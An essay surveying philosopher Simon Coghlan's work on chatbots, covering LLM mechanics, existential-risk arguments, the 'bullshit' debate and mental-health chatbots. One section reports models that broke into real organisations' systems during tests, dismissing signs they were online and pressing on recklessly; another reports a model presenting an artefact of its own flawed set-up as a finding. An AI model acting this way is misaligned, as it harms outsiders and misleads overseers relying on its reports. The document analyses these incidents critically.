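# Simon Coghlan on ChatGPT and other AI chatbots

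## Who Simon Coghlan is and what the writing on chatbots consists of

Simon Coghlan is a moral philosopher and former veterinarian who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne. Since 2021 he has worked, usually with colleagues, on the ethics of chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Like its rivals Claude and Gemini, it runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. Coghlan asks whether chatbots understand anything, whether they deceive the people who talk to them, and what their makers owe those people. Most of his questions are older than the systems themselves. He has also written about people's misplaced trust in AI output and their unwarranted distrust of one another.

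### From the clinic to digital ethics

Simon Coghlan is a Senior Lecturer in Digital Ethics in the University of Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems and has a doctorate from the Australian Catholic University, according to his Melbourne profile. He is also a deputy director of the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), as is Marc Cheong, his co-author on a 2026 digital ethics textbook. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln prints short biographies of both for the book. Before he moved into computing, Coghlan worked as a vet. He spent over 20 years in small animal practice, according to *S. Coghlan*, a CTI Meeting Technology biography for a veterinary congress. In 2016, when he reviewed a book on the ethics of pet keeping, the Australian Book Review introduced him as a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University and a working vet at a Melbourne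 clinic for companion animals.

Chatbots are a modest part of his output. The philosophy directory PhilPeople lists papers on the dignity of animals, violence against animals in video games, the harm AI can do to animals, and vets as strong advocates for their patients. The bibliography *Simon Coghlan* adds work on robots in aged care and trust in medical AI. He has led a research stream on animals and AI at CAIDE (University of Melbourne, *Animals and AI*). ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, lists "Chatbots and ethics" among his projects, along with robot ethics and animal welfare. He discussed animals, robots and AI in *Animals, Robots and Ethics* (2020), an interview on the Melbourne radio station 3CR, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

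Coghlan's veterinary background explains a good deal about how he works, including his tendency to draw on professional ethics when he writes about machines. A vet treats a patient who cannot speak up and takes instructions from a client who pays. A somewhat similar division arises when a company puts a chatbot between itself and its customers.

The clearest case is *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, in which Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) ask what a good search engine would be. They start from a classic article by the bioethicists Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel on how doctors may relate to patients. The Emanuels' paternalistic doctor selects the facts that will steer the patient to the "right" treatment, while the informative doctor gives patients the facts and lets them choose. The interpretive doctor helps patients work out what they value, and the deliberative doctor argues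 with them about those values. An instrumental doctor puts some wider goal, such as the good of society, ahead of the patient.

Coghlan and his co-authors describe four roles for search engines: Customer Servant, Librarian, Journalist and Teacher. A Customer Servant returns only what matches the query as typed. A Librarian tries to infer what the user wants, partly from past behaviour, and so may offer more moon-landing conspiracy theories to a user who has shown an interest in them.

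Coghlan and his co-authors aim to set out the options clearly enough for lawyers, engineers and ethicists to argue about them, but don't choose one. They test the roles on web search during the COVID-19 pandemic. A regulator who wants to know whether a search engine should push down false medical claims will find several possible answers but no recommendation. The options may matter more for chatbots, which the paper discusses towards the end. A search engine shows a page of links and lets the reader choose among them, while a chatbot usually selects the material itself and returns one composed reply.

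### The writings in order of date

Coghlan wrote most of this work with co-authors, and a paper with six authors can't be taken as his view alone. Two items are commentary for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers. The rest is scholarship, some of which is about AI that watches people and does not involve chatbots.

- 2021, research project: "Questioning the Chatbot" examined the customer-service chatbots of Australian telecom companies.
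- 2021, journal article: "Good Proctor or 'Big Brother'?", which Coghlan wrote with Tim Miller and Jeannie Paterson, deals with software that supervises students during online exams.
- 2023, journal article: Coghlan, Leins and colleagues (2023), in *To chat or bot to chat*, review the ethics of chatbots for mental health. The other authors are Susie Sheldrick, Marc Cheong, Piers Gooding and Simon D'Alfonso. The review came out seven months after ChatGPT, but its examples are mostly older products such as Woebot and Replika.
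- 2025, journal article: the search engine paper, with Hui Xian Chia, Falk Scholer and Damiano Spina.
- 2025, journal article: "Cut the crap" is a reply to a much-read paper that called ChatGPT's output bullshit. Coghlan wrote it with David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology.
- 2025, public commentary: in *The Conversation* that October, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, gave five experts' answers to the question in the title. The other panellists were Sarah Vivienne Bentley, Seyedali Mirjalili and Coghlan. Each expert answered separately, so here Coghlan's part is plainly his own.
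- 2025, public commentary: a second article in *The Conversation* concerns misplaced trust in AI output and misplaced suspicion of human work.
- 2026, conference paper: Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, asked 132 Australian university students about cameras that track their attention or emotions. Coghlan is third of six authors, with Dana McKay, George Buchanan and Wally Smith. He also has a journal article and a book chapter from the same year on AI that monitors students.
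- 2026, journal article: "Informing Patients About Use of AI Tools" appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Its title echoes Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), on an article in the same journal.

The telecom project shows what worried people about chatbots before LLMs became widespread. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) gave the university $54,003 for the project in its 2021 grant round. The researchers were to weigh the gains for consumers against the risks of harm, and to recommend ways for consumers to cope with those risks. According to its full title, the project would judge the bots on service, transparency, safety, privacy and security.

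Those complaints have continued. In AAP's *Complaints rise again as telcos frustrate customers*, Coghlan's Melbourne colleague Reeva Lederman describes customers who feel caught in a loop where nobody will answer their question. The same report cites a US survey in which 64 per cent of people preferred that companies not use AI for customer service. A scripted telecom bot typically fails by getting stuck, while an LLM seldom gets stuck and typically fails by making something up.

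### How a chatbot produces an answer

Early chatbots were rule-based. They matched the user's words to a branch of a decision tree written by a programmer and printed the reply stored there. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* distinguishes these from retrieval-based chatbots, which pick the most suitable response to the user's input, and from AI chatbots. The LLM chatbots that prompted most of the recent debate are AI chatbots, and nobody writes their replies in advance.

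An LLM works by continuing a text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a statistical model of how tokens (words or pieces of words) follow one another in human language. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the program turns the words into numbers, runs them through a large network, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For illustration, "Canberra" might get 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06, and all the other tokens together 0.04. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. If it draws "Canberra", it repeats the process with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and continues until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a full stop follows "Canberra" with probability 0.6, the probability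 of getting "Canberra" and then a full stop is 0.90 × 0.6, or 0.54.

A model with only this first training is poor at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further on sample dialogues, then ask people to pick the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, and they adjust the LLM until its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The LLM therefore moves towards answers people prefer, which are not always true.

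The further training also shapes what a chatbot outputs about itself. Developers have tuned some commercial models to deny firmly that they are conscious, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* points out, while other models allow a more open-minded discussion. Neither kind of response is good evidence about whether a model is conscious.

A fluent answer can therefore be false. With the odds above, about six runs in a hundred will name Sydney, even though the model ranks Canberra far higher. Developers can reduce that kind of error by making the draw favour the most likely token. Errors are harder to reduce when the training text never contained the fact. If someone asks what year a small veterinary clinic in a country town opened, the model may spread its odds over 1987, 1994, 2003 and dozens of other years. It will then give one of them in the same confident wording it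 used for "Canberra", because it learned that wording from millions of examples. Further training can raise the odds of "I don't know", but a rater who cannot check the date may well prefer an answer that gives one.

Chatbots in late 2026 draw on more than their training. In April 2023, *ChatGPT* (Snoswell, 2023), an explainer by a later fellow panellist of Coghlan's, described chat-based search as having only just arrived. Chatbots now routinely search the web, run code and act as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps, which they mostly did not do in 2023. The LLM still works by continuing text. It outputs a command, such as a search query, then ordinary software executes the command and pastes the result into the text, and the LLM continues from there. Finding a web page with the clinic's opening date makes the LLM more likely to give the right year, but a page with a mistaken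 date makes a wrong answer more likely. An agent's mistakes may also do other damage, such as deleting a file.

### Hallucination and anthropomorphism

Fluent but false output is commonly called hallucination, but the term is disputed. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), the paper that Coghlan and Gunkel answered, proposes replacing it with "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. The paper had been read more than 400,000 times when Times Higher Education reported on it. Part of its complaint is that "hallucination" is a flattering metaphor that humanises AI. This narrow point seems right, because hallucination in a person is a failure of senses that usually work, whereas an LLM produces false output by the same procedure as true output. It is unclear whether "bullshit" humanises AI any less.

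The dispute over words arises from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to things that are not human. The standard example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist. He meant to show how superficial communication between people and machines was. Coghlan and colleagues recount that Weizenbaum's own assistant began telling the program personal things, despite knowing what it was and how little it could do. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to ascribe human traits and intentions to computers, even when they may know that the computers lack them.

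LLMs are far more fluent than ELIZA, and their fluency may be what leads people to treat them as agents. Contributors to the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute argue that people take a command of language as a sign of agency. They cite studies in which babies too young to talk often respond more to whether something can communicate than to whether it looks like a typical agent. They worry most that treating chatbots as agents could do practical harm when chatbots hallucinate, because someone who believes a knowledgeable speaker produced the sentences has less reason to check them.

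Coghlan is more sceptical than most that people who feel sorry for a robot, or call it sad, usually believe it has feelings. He compares them to people who weep at a film without believing that the character suffered. He allows that advanced chatbots might be different. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT feels nothing can still make other mistakes about it, such as believing a date it invented.

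## Whether chatbots understand, and whether they threaten humanity

In October 2025, Coghlan gave his bluntest account of what chatbots can't do, on a five-member panel asked whether AI poses an existential risk. The panel's introduction cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Coghlan, Aaron Snoswell and Sarah Vivienne Bentley answered no, and the other two panellists answered yes.

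In about 180 words, Coghlan argues that chatbots understand too little for a dangerous superintelligence to be near, and that talk of such a threat distracts from the harm AI already causes.

### What counts as an existential risk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that writers on both sides of the AI debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" loosely. They propose using "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more widely, to include a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity can't recover.

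Coghlan doesn't define the term. He writes of "global devastation" and counts climate change among the genuine existential dangers, which suggests the wider sense, since climate change is more likely to wreck societies than to kill everyone. But the wider sense makes his "no" harder to defend, because it would also include a permanent surveillance state run with AI, which wouldn't require superintelligence.

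### The argument from lack of understanding

A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usual definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Coghlan's case that none is close can be set out in five steps:

1. Current fears of an AI catastrophe stem from advances in generative AI, especially LLMs.
2. LLMs make pattern-based predictions about what text will satisfy a user.
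3. They lack a reliable capacity for logical, factual and conceptual understanding.
4. In these respects they cannot understand, and so cannot act, as humans can.
5. So there is little evidence that a superintelligence able to devastate the world is coming soon.

He adds a concession. A breakthrough that overcomes these limits can't be ruled out, but nobody should assume one either.

The argument that chatbots lack understanding because they predict text is weaker than it looks. "Prediction" describes how a chatbot produces text but doesn't specify what the network computes in order to predict well. To continue "347 × 29 =" correctly, a program has to produce 10,063, and the most reliable way to do that for any pair of numbers is to multiply. Coghlan's claim about understanding therefore depends on how well the models perform, and their performance has changed a good deal since he wrote.

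### Logic, and the proofs of late 2026

Later events have weakened the claim about logic the most. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. For example, the rule that doubles horizontal distances in a plane and triples vertical ones sends every point on the horizontal axis to a point on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Every linear operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has an invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. Formally, they asked whether every bounded linear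 operator T on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space H has a closed subspace M, other than {0} and H, such that Tx lies in M whenever x does. Claude constructed an operator with no such M, so the answer is no.

The construction takes the limit of operators built on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. The proof supposes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. An internal research model found it on 14 November, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Nine days earlier Claude had read a construction taken from an OpenAI result on a related but more modest question. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude on the wording.

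Claude's proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras cautions. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself compared the formal statement with the original problem, found that they match, and ran the proof through three separate checkers. When the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspace M be closed, the proof failed, as it should.

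Coghlan compares chatbots with what humans can do, and human specialists have had trouble with this problem. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general class of spaces in the 1980s, posted a paper in 2023 that also reached the opposite answer.

Coghlan could reply that he wrote of a *reliable* capacity, and that the checker supplies the reliability. A model might produce forty broken arguments for each sound one, and Lean would reject the forty. That point is fair for short proofs but weaker for very long ones. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. The hypothesis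 is a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, and the Lean proof runs to 17 million lines. Because a checker only rejects invalid steps, something else has to keep finding valid ones throughout a proof of that length.

### Reliability on ordinary work

Coghlan's claim holds up better for work that no program can check. The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

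*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, with slightly older models, the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfies, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected work that scored 65 per cent, or sent it back, if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier items.

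One failure from that round fits Coghlan's description closely. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who understood what the limit was for would have suspected the set-up first. The error is conceptual, and flawless logic in the rest of the analysis wouldn't have fixed it.

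Other results suggest that the gap is closing. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index of freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, in which human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent, partly because the software around the model was better.

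Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds important gaps, but they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

Coghlan was right that reliability is uneven, and it still is. His phrase "any time soon" now seems less justified. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend. His concession also assumes that only a breakthrough would overcome the limits he lists, but much of the progress since has come from LLMs with more training and better tools.

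### Whether success amounts to understanding

Even if a model made no mistakes, someone could still deny that it understands. Whether that denial matters depends on what "understand" means. If it means a reliable grasp of logic, facts and concepts that shows in a model's work, then tests provide direct evidence of it, and the proofs of 2026 refute much of what Coghlan says about logic. If it means something more, such as knowing what the words are about, no test score will settle whether a model has it.

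The Riemann proof has shown mathematicians that the hypothesis is true but not why, and the Lean code is no evidence that Claude knows why either. Romero relates that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The invariant subspace proof, by contrast, is short enough that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of it. Being able to say why a result holds is the usual sign that a person understands it. A short proof with an intelligible idea is therefore better evidence of understanding than 17 million correct lines, though a determined sceptic will answer that an explanation is only more text.

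That sceptic's view doesn't help Coghlan much, however. Coghlan writes that AI cannot understand "and thus cannot act" as humans can. This follows only if the lack of understanding affects what the system does. He therefore needs the sense of understanding that tests can measure, and any new test result could count against his claim.

### Whether harm needs understanding

Coghlan also needs the unstated premise that an AI must understand as humans do before it can devastate the world. The clearest recent evidence on this is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

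Anthropic found that the models reasoned in a biased way, tending to dismiss or misread signs that they were on the real internet. It also found them reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when this could hurt outsiders. The company had first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation, but it later regretted relying so heavily on their stated beliefs. When its researchers edited the record of the worst case to make the real setting clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

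It's hard to say whether that model misunderstood its situation or understood it well enough and proceeded anyway. Real organisations suffered the break-ins either way. A system that is good at breaking into computers can do harm even if it misunderstands the facts, and the misunderstanding may make the harm worse.

These harms were small by the standard of the panel's question. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. Coghlan could fairly say that a takeover would require long planning against people who fight back, and that an agent this confused about its surroundings would make mistakes. That is a decent reply about takeover, but it doesn't cover misuse, the other route to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, in which a human supplies the intention and much of the understanding. Their example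 is a drug-discovery system that researchers showed could be used to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, without needing to understand what a weapon is.

Misuse is central to one of the panel's two "yes" answers, Niusha Shafiabady's. Snoswell calls current systems "stochastic parrots" with brittle foundations, while Shafiabady sees leading models rapidly gaining general abilities. Shafiabady expects those abilities to make large-scale misuse more likely and to erode human control, and cites surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median chance of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5 per cent. Misuse is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse. These operations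 fell short of threatening extinction, but Shafiabady's argument is about what growing capability will lead to.

Seyedali Mirjalili answers "yes" because of militarisation, and worries less about AI taking over than about people using it to destroy civilisation, through weapons with less human control, an arms race and perhaps a world war. Coghlan's argument does little to counter this concern, because a lack of understanding makes a weapon more dangerous if it causes the weapon to misidentify its target, and an arms race can happen as long as governments believe the weapons work.

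Mirjalili's view is close to that of two of the panellists who said no. Snoswell holds that all AI risks stem from human choices, and Bentley that any threat would appear to be "human, not machine". They treat the human origin of the danger as a reason to answer no, while Mirjalili treats it as part of the reason to answer yes. The three-to-two count is therefore a poor measure of how much the five disagree. Swoboda and colleagues warn that if every harm counts as a human failing once someone traces it back far enough, the point becomes trivial, because it is true of any technology.

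### The distraction argument

Coghlan also argues that overemphasising speculative threats risks distracting the public from biased automated decisions, job displacement and copyright infringement. It could draw attention away from climate change too, to which AI may contribute through its heavy energy use.

Coghlan's concern about job displacement is in slight tension with his claim that AI's intelligence is seriously limited, since a system that does more of people's work is usually more capable. Both can be true, because employers may replace staff with AI that does the work worse. But if AI gets better at freelance projects, that would support his concern about jobs while weakening his claim about limited intelligence.

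Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. They first posted their analysis in January 2025, nine months before the panel, so it isn't a reply to Coghlan. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
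- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

Another premise is that, if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find the causal link weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. Executives have long had a strong influence on policy, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play down risks. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They accept that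 there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that the extinction debate has displaced everything else. It is less decisive against the milder claim that the debate has distracted some people from AI ethics. The examples come mostly from 2023 and 2024, and although interest in AI ethics has been steady, it might have grown faster without the other debate. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

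Coghlan makes the milder kind of claim, that *over*emphasis *risks* distraction, so he doesn't need the four effects. But he does need a standard for how much emphasis is right. If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near the 5 per cent that Shafiabady cites, a great deal of attention is justified. He can call that attention excessive only by showing that the threat is remote, and for that he has to rely on the argument about understanding.

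He also needs a case in which one concern displaced the other, such as a regulator that shelved an inquiry into biased decisions to study superintelligence, or a research funder that moved its money. His short answer doesn't give one. The climate example may be the hardest to support, since people who fear superintelligence often want companies to build AI more slowly, which would probably also save electricity. Some remedies serve both concerns. Shafiabady asks for independent evaluation and rigorous testing before release to prevent a catastrophe, and the same tests could look for biased decisions.

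## Whether chatbots deceive, and what their users are owed

A chatbot can mislead people without understanding anything. Philosophers disagree about what to call its false answers, and Coghlan joined the debate in 2025 with "Cut the crap", a paper written with David Gunkel. The choice of term matters because each one suggests a different cause for the error and a different party to blame.

### Frankfurt's definition, applied to ChatGPT

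Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, distinguishes bullshitters from liars. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Frankfurt adds that bullshitters may not want to deceive anyone about the facts, but they always misrepresent what they are up to. A student who talks confidently in class without having done the reading fits the description, though some of what the student says may be right by luck.

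In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater loosen this definition to include any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about his or her agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, and so produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that passes for human writing, which is a different aim from accuracy. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but a rock doesn't produce meaningful sentences that look like assertions.

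Hicks and colleagues' case for hard bullshit is more speculative. Training shapes a model somewhat as selection shapes an animal, and some philosophers think that such a process can give a thing purposes. If so, ChatGPT's purpose is to seem like a normal conversation partner with its own beliefs and aims, which would be deceptive about what it is. Hicks and colleagues admit that this argument depends on contested views about the mind.

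The same three philosophers write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true. On their account, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would be bullshit if ChatGPT produced it.

The argument by cases is weakest where it appeals to design. That appeal fits a program trained only to continue text. Developers then train the model further on people's preferences, and people often prefer a correct answer when they can recognise one. This doesn't give the model a concern for truth, but it makes "indifferent" a poor description of its design.

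### The reply by Gunkel and Coghlan

Gunkel and Coghlan agree that LLMs produce bullshit some of the time. They want to find it in the text, though, and not in the attitude of whoever or whatever produced the text. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk that builds on their reply, sets out three reasons they give:

- Models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Their output can still be bullshit because of faults such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity".
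- A human bullshitter doesn't care about the truth of a statement but could. Whether an LLM could care is highly contentious, so the comparison anthropomorphises it.
- A good account should be selective, because LLMs don't produce bullshit all the time.

Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the review. Gunkel and Coghlan can agree with them, while Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

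This selectivity has a drawback, and Hicks and colleagues have a point here that the reply does not refute. Suppose a chatbot correctly guesses the year a country vet's clinic opened. The answer is fine if judged by the output, but the user who relied on it ran the same risk as someone who got a wrong guess. Anyone deciding whether to trust the next answer also needs to know that this one was a guess.

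Gunkel and Coghlan also give their alternative only as a list of faults, as Wyatt points out. Under the definition he proposes, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented reading list meets that condition. A careful doctor's honest misdiagnosis might meet it too, though few people would call that bullshit, so the definition probably needs to refer to how the statement came about.

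An earlier proposal does refer to the process but avoids most of the objections. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, says that a model is bullshitting when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed the content for truth or falsity. The definition doesn't mention attitudes, so it applies to a machine without humanising it. It also doesn't count every answer as bullshit. A model that relies on next-word prediction alone is bullshitting, but one that looks something up and reports what it finds is not, even if the source is wrong.

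In Fisher's example, ChatGPT was asked in October 2023 to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced five paragraphs about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but further training could also have made the denial more likely without any check. Fisher's argument doesn't depend on the checking explanation.

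The three reasons in the reply therefore work well against Hicks and colleagues but less well against Fisher. Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated account of the process might overcome two of them. Fisher's definition also suits the chatbots of late 2026, which routinely search the web, so many of their factual answers involve some checking. When one of those answers is wrong, "error" may be a better word than "bullshit".

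Others doubt that the word "bullshit" is worth arguing about. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject it along with "hallucination" and "confabulation", because they think none of these mental metaphors helps explain why chatbots get facts wrong. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks the more practical question of when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program.

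### Who is to blame for the pond

Calling ChatGPT's story about John Major a lie implies that ChatGPT believed the story was false and wanted Fisher to believe it. ChatGPT would then be to blame, which is hard to accept if the program has no beliefs.

The word "hallucination" suggests that ChatGPT misperceived something and that nobody was careless. Hicks and colleagues relay the worry that the term lets companies blame the model for faulty output instead of taking responsibility. They add that it points engineers to the wrong fix, because a program that perceives nothing won't necessarily improve when given better input.

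"Bullshit" implies carelessness without specifying whose. Slater, Humphries and Hicks warn that attributing agency to these programs may shift blame away from the people who program and use them. Their warning applies to their own position, since calling ChatGPT a bullshitter also attributes agency to it. Gunkel and Coghlan do better because they use the word to describe only the story, but their use doesn't identify anyone to blame. Blame depends on who released a program that would invent a garden party, what they told people about the program, and whether someone who repeated the story should have checked it first.

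Whether ChatGPT *deceived* anyone depends on a similar choice. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the answer depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions, which may stay unsettled for a long time. If causing a false belief is enough, ChatGPT deceives everyone who believes the story. The wider sense is more useful for deciding what users are owed, because a person who acts on a false answer is no better off if ChatGPT didn't intend to mislead them.

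### Truth-tracking without understanding

"Cut the crap" appeared in the same year as Coghlan's statement that LLMs lack reliable understanding. The two positions are consistent, since a thermometer tracks the temperature without understanding it, and a model can often be right without being reliable.

The methods are less consistent. In his paper with Gunkel, Coghlan judges a chatbot by what it produces, whereas on the panel about existential risk he started from how it works. If output is the right test for bullshit, it arguably should also count heavily as a test of understanding. Gunkel's influence on the paper may partly explain the difference.

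### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A chatbot can also give people a false idea of what they are talking to. Coghlan and colleagues noted in their 2023 review that many public-facing chatbots disclose at the start that they aren't people, while others don't make this very clear. Woebot, a therapy chatbot, went further and warned users that it wasn't capable of "really understanding" what they needed.

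Such warnings are the least that a company owes its users, but they may not be enough. Woebot's warning was written in the first person. In a review of research on the ethics of human-like chatbots, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) list first-person pronouns and phrases such as "I understand" among the cues that lead people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. A first-person warning may therefore slightly reinforce the impression it is meant to correct. Users may also confide in a chatbot even when they know what it is, as Weizenbaum's assistant did with ELIZA.

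Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based chatbots, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including rapport and trust. A small average effect can still matter when many people use a product, and the effect on some users may be larger.

Companies have reasons to keep human-like cues. Microsoft has described the ability to form an emotional connection with users as part of the appeal of social chatbots. Its chatbot Xiaoice had a personality modelled on a teenage girl and more than 660 million users, according to the 2023 review. Ferrario and colleagues observe that human-like design can serve a company's interest in keeping people engaged while the harm falls on users and institutions. They also report the opposing view that human-like chatbots may support people's autonomy and well-being. For example, someone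 who finds an official form intimidating may manage better with a friendly chatbot.

### Users who are unwell

In their 2023 review, Coghlan and colleagues use five principles to assess chatbots that offer information, advice or therapy for mental health. Four come from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. AI ethicists added a fifth, explicability, which means being open about how a technology works and accountable for what it does. Each principle holds unless another outweighs it. For example, if a patient faces a long waiting list and a chatbot is the only help available, the good it may do can justify some risk of harm.

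*Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* (Vilaza and McCashin, 2021) had already applied the same framework of five principles to chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy. The later review's contribution lies more in the four problems it discusses.

One concern is the loss of human involvement. Coghlan and his co-authors argue that chatbots can't feel empathy or fully reproduce the relationship between therapist and patient, and that they need supervision, which may take time that staff would otherwise spend with people. Lawbot, which Cambridge students built to help victims of sexual assault deal with the legal system, shows what can go wrong outside therapy. It used an overly strict checklist to decide what counted as a crime, and it directed people to a police station but not to support services.

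There was also little evidence in 2023 that mental health chatbots worked. The reviewers feared that governments would still use them as a cheap substitute for human care. They also pointed out that a company can link chat records to a person's other online behaviour, and that someone can often work out whose "anonymous" data it is.

They say people typically overlook the remaining problem. A user who has come to trust a chatbot might disclose a crime, such as child abuse. A therapist who heard this could have a legal duty to report it, but it may be unclear whether the company that stores the conversation has one. Failing to report could leave a victim in danger, while a mistaken report could seriously harm an innocent person.

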